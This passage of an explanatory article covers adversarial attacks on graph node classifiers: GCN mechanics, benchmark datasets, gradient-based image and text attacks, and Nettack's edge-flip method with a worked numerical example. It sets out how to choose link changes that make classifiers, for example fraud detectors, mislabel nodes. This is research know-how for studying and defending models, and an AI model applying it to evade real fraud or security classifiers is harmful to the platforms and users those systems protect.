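# Topological adversarial attacks on graph node classifiers

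## Graphs, node classifiers and adversarial examples

A topological adversarial attack on a graph node classifier is a deliberate change to a network's links or set of nodes that makes a machine-learning model mislabel one or more nodes. The model might sort a payment service's accounts into honest and fraudulent, or an archive's papers into subjects, based partly on which accounts or papers link to which. Anyone who can create links can try to influence the labels. For example, a fraudster can try to pass as honest by trading with reputable customers, leaving his own record unchanged. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* as the first study of such attacks on attributed graphs, whose nodes carry data of their own. They pointed out that these models are likely to be used on the web, where false data is easy to inject.

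### A citation network as two matrices

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Citations have a direction, but most work on node classification treats the edges as undirected. The degree of a node is the number of edges it has.

The classifier takes two matrices as input. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with A(u,v) = 1 if an edge joins u and v, and 0 otherwise. In an undirected graph, A(u,v) equals A(v,u), so adding or removing one edge changes two entries. The feature matrix X has one row per node, which describes that node without reference to its edges. In Cora, the most familiar citation network, each node is a paper, and its row has 1,433 entries, one for each word in a dictionary. An entry is 1 if the paper contains the word and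 0 if it doesn't.

Almost all entries of the adjacency matrix A are zero. Cora's 2,708 papers form 3,665,278 pairs, of which only 5,278 have an edge, so the average degree is just under four. An attacker therefore has millions of links to add and comparatively few to remove, and a typical paper has so few neighbours that adding one or two changes its neighbourhood considerably.

### Learning from few labels

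Node classification is the task of predicting a class for every node when only some nodes, usually very few, have labels. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per class. That is 140 papers in Cora (about 5% of the total) and 60 in PubMed, a medical citation network of 19,717 papers. They used 500 more labelled papers to choose settings and another 1,000 to measure accuracy.

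Their training was transductive. The model was given the whole graph, including the features and links of the test papers, but not those papers' labels. This suits someone who has a complete archive and wants to fill in missing subjects. Inductive training uses only part of the graph, and the test nodes arrive later with their edges, as new accounts do on a platform. The choice affects what counts as an attack. Zügner and colleagues observed that test data in the transductive setting is also training data, so tampering with it before training also affects the training. Transductive testing can also make a defence look more robust than it is.

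### The graph convolutional network

Most classifiers for this task are graph neural networks (GNNs), and most GNNs work by message passing. Each node has a vector, and in every round the model replaces it with a combination of the node's current vector and a summary of its neighbours' vectors (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). The order of the neighbours makes no difference and all nodes share the same update rule, so one trained model can run on graphs of any size or shape.

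The standard victim in the attack literature is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. One layer of it computes

H′ = σ(D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) H W)

- H holds the current vectors, one row per node. In the first layer H is simply X.
- Ã is A with ones on the diagonal, which gives every node an edge to itself, so that its own vector enters the average along with its neighbours'.
- D̃ is a diagonal matrix of degrees, counted in Ã. Each entry is therefore the ordinary degree plus one.
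- W is a matrix of weights. Training sets its values, and all nodes share it.
- σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.
- H′ holds the new vectors.

For a single node v, the formula takes a weighted sum of the vectors of v and its neighbours, multiplies it by W and applies σ. Each node u in the sum has weight 1/√(d̃(u)·d̃(v)), where d̃ is degree plus one. If v is a paper with three neighbours, then d̃(v) = 4 and its own vector gets weight 1/4. A neighbour with no other links has d̃ = 2 and gets about 0.35, while one with 99 links has d̃ = 100 and gets 0.05, so neighbours with fewer links count for more. Adding one edge to v brings the new neighbour's vector into the sum and raises d̃(v) to 5, which reduces the weight of every vector already there.

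The usual GCN has two layers. Writing Â for the whole product D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2), its output is

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁)

where softmax turns each row of scores into probabilities that sum to one, so that Z holds a probability for each node and class. To get v's row of Z, the second layer mixes the hidden vectors of v and its neighbours. The first layer made each of those hidden vectors by mixing the features of that neighbour and *its* neighbours. The prediction for v therefore draws on the features of every node within two links and of no node further away. With K layers the reach is K links. Edges have slightly longer reach than features: a new edge between a node two links from v and some stranger changes the former's degree, and the degree appears in the weights, so v's scores move a little even though the stranger's words never arrive.

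The network has only two layers because too many would make the nodes hard to tell apart. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that multiplying by Â is a form of Laplacian smoothing, which averages the vectors of linked nodes and so makes them more similar. A little smoothing helps, but they also proved that if it is repeated endlessly, the vectors throughout a connected part of the graph converge until they differ only by the nodes' degrees, and then no classifier could recover the classes. Kipf and Welling got their best results on the citation networks with two or three layers.

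### Why links help, and when they hurt

To measure what the links contribute, one can delete Â from the formula, which leaves an ordinary multilayer perceptron that takes only node features (the MLP baseline). Li and colleagues ran this comparison on Cora with 20 labels per class. One layer reached 53% accuracy without links and 71% with them, while two layers reached 56% and 80%. Nearly all the improvement came from the averaging rather than the extra depth.

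Averaging works because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. Two papers about neural networks may share few dictionary words, but the combined words of a paper and its neighbours indicate its topic much more reliably than one sparse row of X. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. The common measure is the edge homophily ratio, the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class, which is 0.81 for Cora. Graphs with a ratio of about 0.5 or more usually count as highly homophilous, by the convention in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021).

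The homophily ratio slightly overstates homophily because some edges would join nodes of the same class by chance. With two equal classes, chance alone gives a ratio of 0.5. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) corrects for the number and balance of classes. Cora drops only to 0.77 under that correction, so its homophily is not just due to chance.

For a GCN, a link between unlike nodes is worse than no link, which matters here because the GCN is the model most people attack. In *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020) built synthetic versions of Cora in which they could set the homophily ratio. At a ratio of 0.7, the GCN reached 84.5% accuracy and the MLP baseline 71.7%. At 0.1, the GCN fell to 37.1%, even though it was trained on that low-homophily graph, while the MLP reached 74.9%. The cause seems to be the way a GCN blends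 a node with its neighbours more than message passing itself, since GraphSAGE, a GNN that keeps a node's own vector separate from the summary of its neighbours, still reached 72.9% on the same graph.

### The usual datasets

Four citation networks recur throughout the literature. The sizes and homophily ratios below come from *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021). The feature counts and accuracies come from Kipf and Welling for the three small graphs and from *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) for ogbn-arxiv.

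| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes | Edge homophily | GCN accuracy | MLP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 1,433 | 7 | 0.81 | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 3,703 | 6 | 0.74 | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 | 0.80 | 79.0% | 71.4% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 0.66 | 71.7% | 55.5% |

The last two columns matter for judging any defence. Edge flips (links added or removed) do not affect the MLP baseline, because it ignores the graph. Ignoring the graph is therefore a perfect defence against them, but it lowers accuracy by the difference between the two columns, which is 26 points on Cora and under 8 on PubMed. If an attack pushes a GCN's accuracy below the MLP figure, ignoring the links would have given better results.

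Of the four graphs, ogbn-arxiv is the closest to a realistic task. Its nodes are computer science papers from a preprint server, its classes are the server's 40 subject areas, and its features are averaged word embeddings (vectors of real numbers that encode meaning) instead of 0/1 word lists. Hu and colleagues split it by date, so models are trained on papers up to 2017, tuned on papers from 2018 and tested on papers from 2019 onwards. They also cite an audit which found that 42% of Cora's nodes leak information between features and labels and 1% are duplicates. For CiteSeer, the figures are 62% and 5%. These defects alone are reason for some caution about results on Cora and CiteSeer, which are also small.

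"Cora" is also several datasets. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Learning Indexer*, trace it to a web portal for computer science papers that McCallum and colleagues described in 2000. Lu and Getoor made a classification task out of it in 2003, and the version most people now use is the one Yang and colleagues released in 2016 with their Planetoid method. Even for this version the edge count varies. Kipf and Welling give 5,429, probably because that figure counts pairs of papers that cite each other twice, and *TAGLAS* (2024) gives 10,556, which is 5,278 counted in both directions. *TAGLAS* uses a re-collected Cora with the papers' titles and abstracts, and its division into training and test papers differs from the original. Other graphs with the name differ in substance:

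- Cora-ML, which Zügner and colleagues attacked, has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges in its largest connected component, the only part they kept. Their CiteSeer, cut down the same way, has 2,110 nodes instead of 3,327.
- Cora-Full, as *FedGraphNN* (2021) lists it, has 19,793 papers, 65,311 links and 70 classes.

An accuracy on one of these says little about an accuracy on another, and comparisons between attack papers sometimes founder on exactly this.

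### The vocabulary of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A standard example is a photograph with pixel changes too faint to see. Altering one photograph at test time affects only that photograph's predicted label. Predictions in a graph depend on each other, so an attacker can change one node's predicted label by manipulating another node, as Zügner and colleagues stressed. They distinguish structure attacks, which change A, from feature attacks, which change X. A topological attack is a structure attack in which the attacker may also attach new nodes.

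Attacks also differ in when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the data given to a model that has already been trained and stays fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data before the model trains on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, uses these terms for all kinds of data. Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who has to anticipate how each change will affect training.

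The budget, Δ, is the largest number of changes the attacker may make. For photographs, a budget has a natural meaning because small enough changes are invisible. Nobody inspects a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, so a budget on edge flips is a rougher measure of the attacker's effort or risk of discovery. A budget that is small for the whole graph can also be large for a single node. Five flips amount to less than 0.1% of Cora's edges, but adding five edges to a paper with four neighbours more than doubles its neighbourhood.

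The classification margin measures how close an attack comes to success. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a GCN gives a paper 2.1 for "neural networks", its true class, and 1.4 for "theory", the runner-up, the margin is 0.7. The attacker tries to push the margin below zero, where the GCN misclassifies the paper. Margins are more informative than accuracy because they also show when an attack almost worked.

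Attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its trained weights. A grey-box attacker knows the data (the graph, the features and the training labels) but not the model, and typically trains a surrogate model and attacks that instead. Edge flips that fool the surrogate often fool the victim model too, a property known as transferability. A black-box attacker can only observe the model's outputs. White-box attacks are the least realistic for an outsider but the most useful for testing, because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge is less likely to fail against one with partial knowledge.

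With these terms the general problem fits on one line. Choose the altered adjacency matrix A′ that solves

maximise L(f(A′, X; θ), y) subject to ‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ

Here f is the classifier with trained weights θ, y holds the correct labels, and L is a loss, which grows as predictions get worse. The expression ‖A′ − A‖₀ counts the entries in which the two matrices differ, and the bound is 2Δ because each flip changes two entries. L can be a node's negated margin when the attack targets that node alone, and it is the sum of many nodes' losses when the attack targets the whole graph. In evasion, θ is trained on the original A and stays fixed, whereas in poisoning θ is trained on A′, so each candidate A′ has its own θ. When the attacker adds nodes, A′ and X gain rows, and the budget covers the new nodes and their edges.

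An attacker cannot feasibly try every option. Cora has about 6.7 trillion possible combinations of two flips, and ogbn-arxiv has over 14 billion pairs of nodes to choose from for the first flip. The attacker also cannot approach a solution through tiny adjustments, as with the brightness of a pixel, because an edge is either present or absent.

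## Before 2018: attacks on images and text, and why edges needed another method

### A tiny step in every pixel

Researchers had a cheap way of attacking image classifiers years before anyone attacked a GCN. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which adds to a picture x the change

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

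Here J is the model's loss, θ its weights and y the correct label. Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓJ is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives all the entries. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves the corresponding pixel value by ε in that direction, so no value changes by more than ε (a max-norm bound).

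A change too small to see can still shift a classifier's output a lot, because its effects add up over many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model that scores a picture x as w·x. If the attacker adds η = ε·sign(w) to the picture, the score rises by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = 0.007, which in their example matched the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image, the score rises by over 1,000 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

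Designers keep deep networks fairly close to linear because that makes them easier to train, and the attack also worked on them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack with ε = 0.25 (a quarter of the range from white to black) produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. For logistic regression, no other change within the bound does more harm.

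These attacks depend on inputs that can each change slightly and on viewers not noticing when all the inputs change. Links meet neither condition. If an attacker added 0.007 to the entry for every absent link of one Cora paper, which has about 2,700 of them, the paper would gain the weight of about 19 links on top of the four it has. Rounding the entries back to 0 and 1 would then undo the attack.

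### Swapping letters and words

Text had already posed the same problem. A small step from "good" along a gradient does not reach another word, and a reader can see any word that changes. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) considered attacking the word embeddings instead of the words. They rejected this because the image method would still shift every word at once, and replacing every word with a near neighbour makes a text read very oddly.

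Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, kept the gradient and gave up the small step. Their victim was a news classifier that reads text letter by letter. It represents each letter as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at that letter's place in the alphabet. Replacing letter a with letter b turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

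∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

where both derivatives belong to the position of the replaced letter. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. To get the exact values, the attacker would have to run the classifier once per candidate, which for a text of L letters and an alphabet of V characters means roughly L·V runs for each change.

The estimate can be wrong because it uses the slope at the current text to predict the effect of replacing a whole letter. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each change. It also uses beam search, which keeps the best few partial attacks (ten in the experiments) at each step, whereas a greedy search keeps only one. When allowed to change 10% of the letters, HotFlip changed 4.18% on average, and it fooled the classifier on over 90% of the texts even when success required a confidence of 0.9 in the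 wrong class. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a report about Soweto as science and technology instead of world news. The changes affected people much less, with the median accuracy of crowd workers falling from 87.49% on clean texts to 85.71% on altered ones.

Swapping whole words was harder because a swap can change the correct answer, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two such swaps per sentence, they found just 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

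Alzantot and colleagues got a far higher success rate by searching over synonyms. Their attack uses the victim model's output scores and needs no gradients. To alter a text, it picks a word at random and looks up its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted so that neighbours are synonyms. It drops those that are unlikely in context according to a language model, then inserts the one that most raises the score of the target label. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 60 altered texts and crosses the better ones for up to 20 generations. Against a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, the attack succeeded on 97% of texts and changed 14.7% of their words. Applying the same step greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52%.

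Different rules probably explain much of the difference between 2% and 97%, because Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to a fifth of the words in texts of up to 100 words. Twenty volunteers judged the sentiment of the altered texts, and their judgements matched the original sentiment 92.3% of the time. But the volunteers could tell that the texts had changed. When they compared the originals with the altered versions on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), the average was 2.23, just on the similar side of the midpoint.

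*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) describes the general form of the synonym attack, in which each word has its own set of candidate replacements and the attacker chooses which K words to replace and with what. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still swaps synonyms greedily, starting with one word and adding more until the prediction changes. It uses LIME, an explanation tool, to find the words worth swapping.

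### Link spam, fraud and noisy clusters

People were manipulating graphs long before graph neural networks existed. Website owners built pages that did little except link to one another, to raise a site's rank in search results. Torkamani and Lowd, in *Adversarial Relational Learning with Antagonistic Costs*, gave web spam and auction fraud as examples of problems that are both relational and adversarial. Research on adversarial learning had mostly assumed that an attacker alters each example separately, but this assumption fails when an object's label depends on related objects.

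Collective classification is the older name for labelling related objects jointly. Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, trained such a classifier against an adversary who could change up to a fixed number of binary attributes. They wrote the problem as a convex quadratic program, so the best weights against the worst-case adversary can be found in polynomial time. The resulting classifier did better than both one that ignored the adversary and one that ignored the relations. However, they considered only feature attacks, in which the links stay fixed. Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, later let the attacker change the links of a similar model. The attacker's optimization problem was then a nonlinear integer program, which they had to relax before they could train against it.

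In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) attacked Pleiades, a network security system, by changing its graph. Pleiades uses failed domain-name lookups to detect malware that generates large numbers of random-looking domain names and tries them in turn to reach its controllers. It builds a graph linking machines to the domains they looked up, groups the domains into clusters, and then classifies each cluster. In the main attack, each infected machine matches every real lookup with a lookup of a decoy domain whose name has a different pattern of letters. The decoys therefore have the same neighbours as the real domains and end up in their clusters.

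An attacker who knew little beyond his own infected machines could make 84% of the clusters too noisy to use. Simple changes to the system's settings cut this to 0.2%. These figures are for clustering, which uses no labels, and the attacker follows a fixed copying rule rather than searching for the most harmful links. Chen and colleagues' distinction between local and global features does apply to node classifiers, though. A local feature depends on only one object, such as the text of one email. A global feature depends on all the objects in the graph, so an attacker who sees only part of the graph cannot compute it.

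Early research on adversarial attacks rarely dealt with graph data. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) listed ten exceptions, only three of them from before 2018.

### Images, text and graphs side by side

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, named three differences between attacking graphs and attacking images. In graphs, the nodes are not independent, test nodes are usually present during training, and the search space is discrete. The table also covers text and compares what counts as a small change.

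| | Images | Text | Links in a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of change | A shift of any size in a pixel value | One letter or word swapped, added or deleted | One edge flip |
| Options for the first change | A continuous range for every pixel | 800, for 100 words with 8 synonyms each | 3,665,278 in Cora |
| Size of the whole search | Infinite, but the gradient gives a direction | About 9 × 10³⁰ for 15 swaps | About 6 × 10³⁰ for 5 flips |
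| What "small" means | No pixel moves by more than ε | Few changes, each close in meaning or spelling | Few flips, sometimes with a limit on graph statistics; no agreed definition |
| Who can judge whether a change shows | Anyone who looks | Anyone who reads the language | Nobody by eye in a large graph |
| Can changing one input alter another's prediction? | Not once the model is trained | Not once the model is trained | Yes |
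| Does the test data enter training? | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, in transductive training |

The text column uses the settings of Alzantot and colleagues, whose attack needed about 15 swaps in 100 words. Five edge flips in Cora give roughly as many combinations as those 15 swaps, but the graph has thousands of times more options at each step. An attacker could try 800 swaps one by one on the victim model, but trying 3.7 million flips would hardly be practical. Attaching links directly to one chosen paper is easier because there are only 2,707 pairs to consider.

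Text is discrete, like graphs, but it is like images on the other two of the three differences that Xu and colleagues listed (the last two rows of the table).

### How far the parallel with text holds

In *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) drew an explicit parallel with natural language processing. They observed that attacking discrete inputs, as is usual with text, is a discrete optimisation problem and much harder to solve than a continuous one, so the fast gradient sign method doesn't apply directly to links either. Their attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix A and adds links one at a time, choosing the one with the largest gradient entry. This is in effect HotFlip's estimate applied to a graph. Adding a link changes an entry of A from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is the gradient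 at that entry, or its negative if the link is being removed.

Xu and colleagues reviewed graphs and text in separate sections and gave discreteness as a difficulty in both. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, thought that lessons from images and language were hard to transfer to graphs, partly because graphs represent data in so many ways and partly because nobody had settled what an imperceptible change to a graph is. They listed several possible measures of the distance between two graphs, such as the number of common neighbours, and noted that few researchers had examined them in depth for this purpose.

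Attacks on text closely resemble attacks on graph nodes in method. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library, describes every text attack by four parts: a goal, a permitted transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues aims for any wrong label and replaces words with their neighbours in embedding space. Its constraints include changing at most 20% of the words and passing a language-model test, and it uses a genetic search. An attack on a node has the same four parts, with a negative classification margin as the goal, an edge flip as the transformation, the budget as a constraint and, most often, a greedy search.

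Text attacks have a counterpart to surrogates too. To attack models whose gradients are hidden, *White-to-Black* (2019) trained a second model on HotFlip's output to produce such attacks itself. Plausibility constraints are also partly similar. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) finds that synonym and paraphrase attacks aim to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid arousing suspicion. Avoiding suspicion is a separate requirement because a synonym can still look out of place, as "wherefore" would if it replaced "why" in a modern text. Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, has a comparable requirement that the graph's degree distribution still look natural.

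For text, Xu and colleagues cite a proof by Lei and colleagues (2018) that choosing paraphrases greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result against certain classifiers. Such guarantees normally depend on diminishing returns, meaning that a change helps less the more changes the attacker has already made. Links can violate that condition. In a two-layer GCN, the prediction for a target v depends only on nodes within two links of v. If papers u and w are both far from v, linking them doesn't affect the prediction. Once the attacker has linked v to u, however, linking u to w lets w's words affect it. A greedy search that scores flips one at a time would at first give the link between u and w a score of zero, even though it becomes useful once v is linked to u.

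Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, came closest to a single theory. They counted an altered input as adversarial if the model misclassifies it and it stays within a set bound of the original, under a measure of equivalence chosen for each field. To find such inputs, they used a beam search that tries every permitted replacement of one symbol and keeps the best. In text, the permitted replacements were near-synonyms. In DNA, they were changes that preserve the encoded protein, and these reduced one classifier's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%.

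Kuleshov and colleagues' experiment on graphs gives only weak support for the parallel. They classified whole graphs of a few dozen nodes and treated two graphs as equivalent if they differed only in the order in which the nodes were listed. The attack reordered the rows of the adjacency matrix without changing any links, and accuracy on one set of proteins fell from 65.4% to 30.1%. A GCN that labels nodes gives each node the same scores however the nodes are numbered, so this attack would not affect it. The attacked classifier evidently depended on the numbering.

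Kuleshov and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why discrete attacks succeed, but it doesn't apply easily to edges. When the vocabulary is large and training texts are limited, some words will correlate with a label by chance, and an attacker can substitute them for neutral words. This requires symbols that recur across examples. The link between two particular papers occurs only once in a single citation network, so it can't become associated with a class in this way, although the words it carries from one paper to the other can.

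The lack of order in a graph also gives an attacker more possible changes to consider. A synonym attack works on a sentence with a fixed number of positions and fills each from a short list. In a citation network, a paper can gain any number of new neighbours from anywhere in the graph, and there is no equivalent of a synonym list to show which of them could fairly replace an old one.

People can't check whether an attack has changed the meaning of a large graph by reading it. In tests of HotFlip's typos and Alzantot's synonyms, human readers mostly still gave the altered text its correct label. There is no comparable check for a false citation between two papers. Researchers have since argued over whether adding links can change a paper's correct label. The paper's words stay the same, but if its links are also evidence of its subject, enough new ones might change the right answer.

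Inserting a distracting sentence is probably the attack on text most similar to adding an edge. As Xu and colleagues recount, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to each passage in a reading comprehension test. The sentence resembled the question but did not contradict the true answer, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. The original words all remained, and the harm came from the added text that the systems processed with them, much as a GCN averages in the words of a new neighbour. But this attack still has to change the passage itself, while an attacker on a graph can leave the target and its own links untouched and change a neighbour's links instead.

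This last possibility has no equivalent in ordinary text classification. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that, before anyone had tested it, it was unclear whether the dependence between nodes would help or hinder an attacker. Predictions that draw on many nodes might be harder to change than predictions from a single input, or one altered node might affect many others. An attacker can combine the two kinds of change on graphs whose nodes carry text, and researchers have studied such combined attacks since 2024.

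### A formula for features but not for edges

A node's features are much more like the pixels of an image than its links are, even when they are 0/1 word lists. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, showed how much this helps the attacker. They removed the ReLU from the GCN, which makes the model linear. With two layers its scores are then Â²XW, where W is the product of the two weight matrices, and a change ΔX in the features moves the scores by Â²ΔXW. They asked which ΔX makes this shift largest when the squares of its entries may add up to at most γ. For 0/1 features each flip adds exactly 1 to that sum, so γ corresponds to a number of flips, except that the relaxed problem also allows fractional changes. The solution is

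ΔX* = √γ · (s / ‖s‖) · w₁ᵀ

- s is a vector with one entry per node, √d̃(v), where d̃(v) is again the node's degree plus one.
- ‖s‖ is the length of s.
- w₁ is the direction in feature space, of length one, to which the combined weights W respond most strongly.

The best attack therefore changes every node's features in the same direction, and only the amount differs. A paper with 99 links gets a change of relative size √100 = 10, and a paper with three links gets √4 = 2. The amounts follow the pattern s because averaging over neighbours leaves s unchanged (Âs = s, from the definition of Â) and cannot enlarge any other pattern. The graph and the weights contribute separate factors, so an attacker can compute each without the other and needs no gradient. As with the fast gradient sign method on logistic regression, the formula is exact for a linear model and approximate for the real one.

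Mafi and colleagues also derived a version for a single target and tested it on an ordinary GCN with ReLU. When it flipped five of the target's own features in Cora, it succeeded against 23.0% of targets, compared with 19.5% for Nettack restricted to features. The gain was mostly in speed, since it took 5 milliseconds per target and Nettack took 352. Without the restriction to whole flips, the general formula did far more damage. A change of total size 10 (γ = 100) spread over all the papers cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 82.7% to 16.0%. But that attack adds fractions of words to every paper, which few real attackers could do.

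Mafi and colleagues left edge changes open, and the GCN formula shows why they are harder. In the linear model, the effects of two feature changes simply add up, since Â²(ΔX₁ + ΔX₂)W is the sum of the two separate shifts. Edge flips change Â itself, which enters the scores squared. If the flips turn Â into Â + E, the new product is

(Â + E)² = Â² + ÂE + EÂ + E²

and the last term contains interactions between flips, such as the pair of links through u in the earlier example.

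E is also more complicated than the flip that causes it, because the flip changes the degrees of both papers. When a paper goes from three links to four, for example, the weight of its own vector falls from 0.25 to 0.20. One flip therefore rescales every message that either paper sends or receives, by a lot if the paper has few links and by very little if it has a hundred. It also changes the vector s, which the formula for features uses. So even in the linear model, each flip the attacker makes leaves the estimated scores of nearby flips out of date.

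## 2018: the first attacks on a single node

Nettack, the attack by Zügner and colleagues, calculates exactly how each permitted change would affect the target's scores in a simplified GCN, then makes the most harmful change. Because edge flips interact, it recomputes the scores after every flip, continuing until the budget runs out. In parallel, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) used trial and error to train a neural network to pick edges. Both attacks target one node at a time.

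### Targets, attackers and influencers

Nettack separates the target t, the node that the attacker wants the model to mislabel, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls. Every edge flip must involve at least one attacker node, and only attacker nodes' features may change. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls other nodes but not the target. Zügner and colleagues gave the examples of buying followers for an account, which is a direct attack, and hijacking its friends' accounts, which is an influencer attack.

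The attacker's problem has two levels. Let y be the target's class and Z*(t,c) the probability that the victim model gives to class c for t. The attacker looks for the altered graph (A′, X′) that solves

maximise max_{c≠y} ln Z*(t,c) − ln Z*(t,y)

where Z* = f(A′, X′; θ*) and θ* = argmin_θ L_train(θ; A′, X′)

The upper line is the negative of the target's classification margin in log-probabilities. The lower line represents training the victim model on the altered graph, and an exact solution would have to repeat this training for every candidate.

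Zügner and colleagues avoided solving the lower-level problem. They trained a surrogate model once on the original graph, froze its weights and searched for the changes that harmed it most. They then trained the victim models from scratch on the altered graph. Nettack therefore searches for changes as an evasion attack would, but most of its published results are for poisoning.

### The linear surrogate

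The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, the same linear model that Mafi and colleagues later used for feature attacks. Its scores are Â²XW. The surrogate can also omit the softmax, which shifts all of a node's log-scores by the same amount and so leaves the differences between classes unchanged.

The product XW scores each node for every class using only that node's features, and edge flips don't affect it. The final scores of the target t are a sum of these scores over all nodes, weighted by t's row of Â². To judge an edge flip, the attacker therefore only needs to know how that row changes.

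### One flip worked through

An example graph has four papers, t, a, v and w, and two links, t–a and v–w. Each paper's score for t's class minus its score for the rival class is +1 for t and a, and −3 for v and w.

Every paper has one link, so every d̃ (degree plus one) is 2, and every non-zero entry of Â is 1/√(2·2) = 0.5. With the nodes ordered t, a, v, w, the t row of both Â and Â² is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The margin of t is 0.5·1 + 0.5·1 = 1, so the surrogate labels t correctly.

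If the attacker removes t–a, the target has no neighbours left and its row becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). The margin is still 1, because t's own words support its class as strongly as a did.

If the attacker adds t–v instead, d̃ rises to 3 for t and v and stays at 2 for a and w. Now Â is

| | t | a | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.333 | 0.408 | 0.333 | 0 |
| a | 0.408 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| v | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.408 |
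| w | 0 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.500 |

and the t row of Â² has these entries:

- t: 0.333² + 0.408² + 0.333² = 0.389
- a: 0.333·0.408 + 0.408·0.500 = 0.340
- v: 0.333·0.333 + 0.333·0.333 = 0.222
- w: 0.333·0.408 = 0.136

The margin is 0.389 + 0.340 − 3·0.222 − 3·0.136, or about −0.35, so the surrogate misclassifies t even though no node's words have changed. Node t has no link to w, but w's words affect the margin through v. Without them, the margin would be about 0.06 and the surrogate would still classify t correctly.

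An influencer attack on the same graph has to go through a. Adding a–v gives t the row (0.417, 0.340, 0.136, 0) and a margin of 0.35. Also adding a–w lowers the margin to 0.03, so the attack still fails after two indirect flips, even though one direct flip succeeds.

### Scoring every flip exactly

A real graph offers thousands of candidates even for a single target, and squaring Â again for each would take far too long. Zügner and colleagues derived an update that takes constant time per entry. It rests on the fact that an entry of Â² has the form

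[Â²](i,j) = S(i,j) / √(d̃(i)·d̃(j)), with S(i,j) = Σₖ Ã(i,k)·Ã(k,j) / d̃(k)

The sum S adds 1/d̃(k) for every node k that has edges to both i and j, counting each node as its own neighbour. If the attacker flips the edge between m and n, only the terms for k = m and k = n can change. The attacker subtracts the old values of those two terms, adds the new ones and divides by the square root of the product of the new degrees of i and j. In the example, S(t,a) starts at 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Adding t–v changes one of the terms to 1/3, so S(t,a) becomes 5/6, and dividing by √(3·2) gives 0.340 again.

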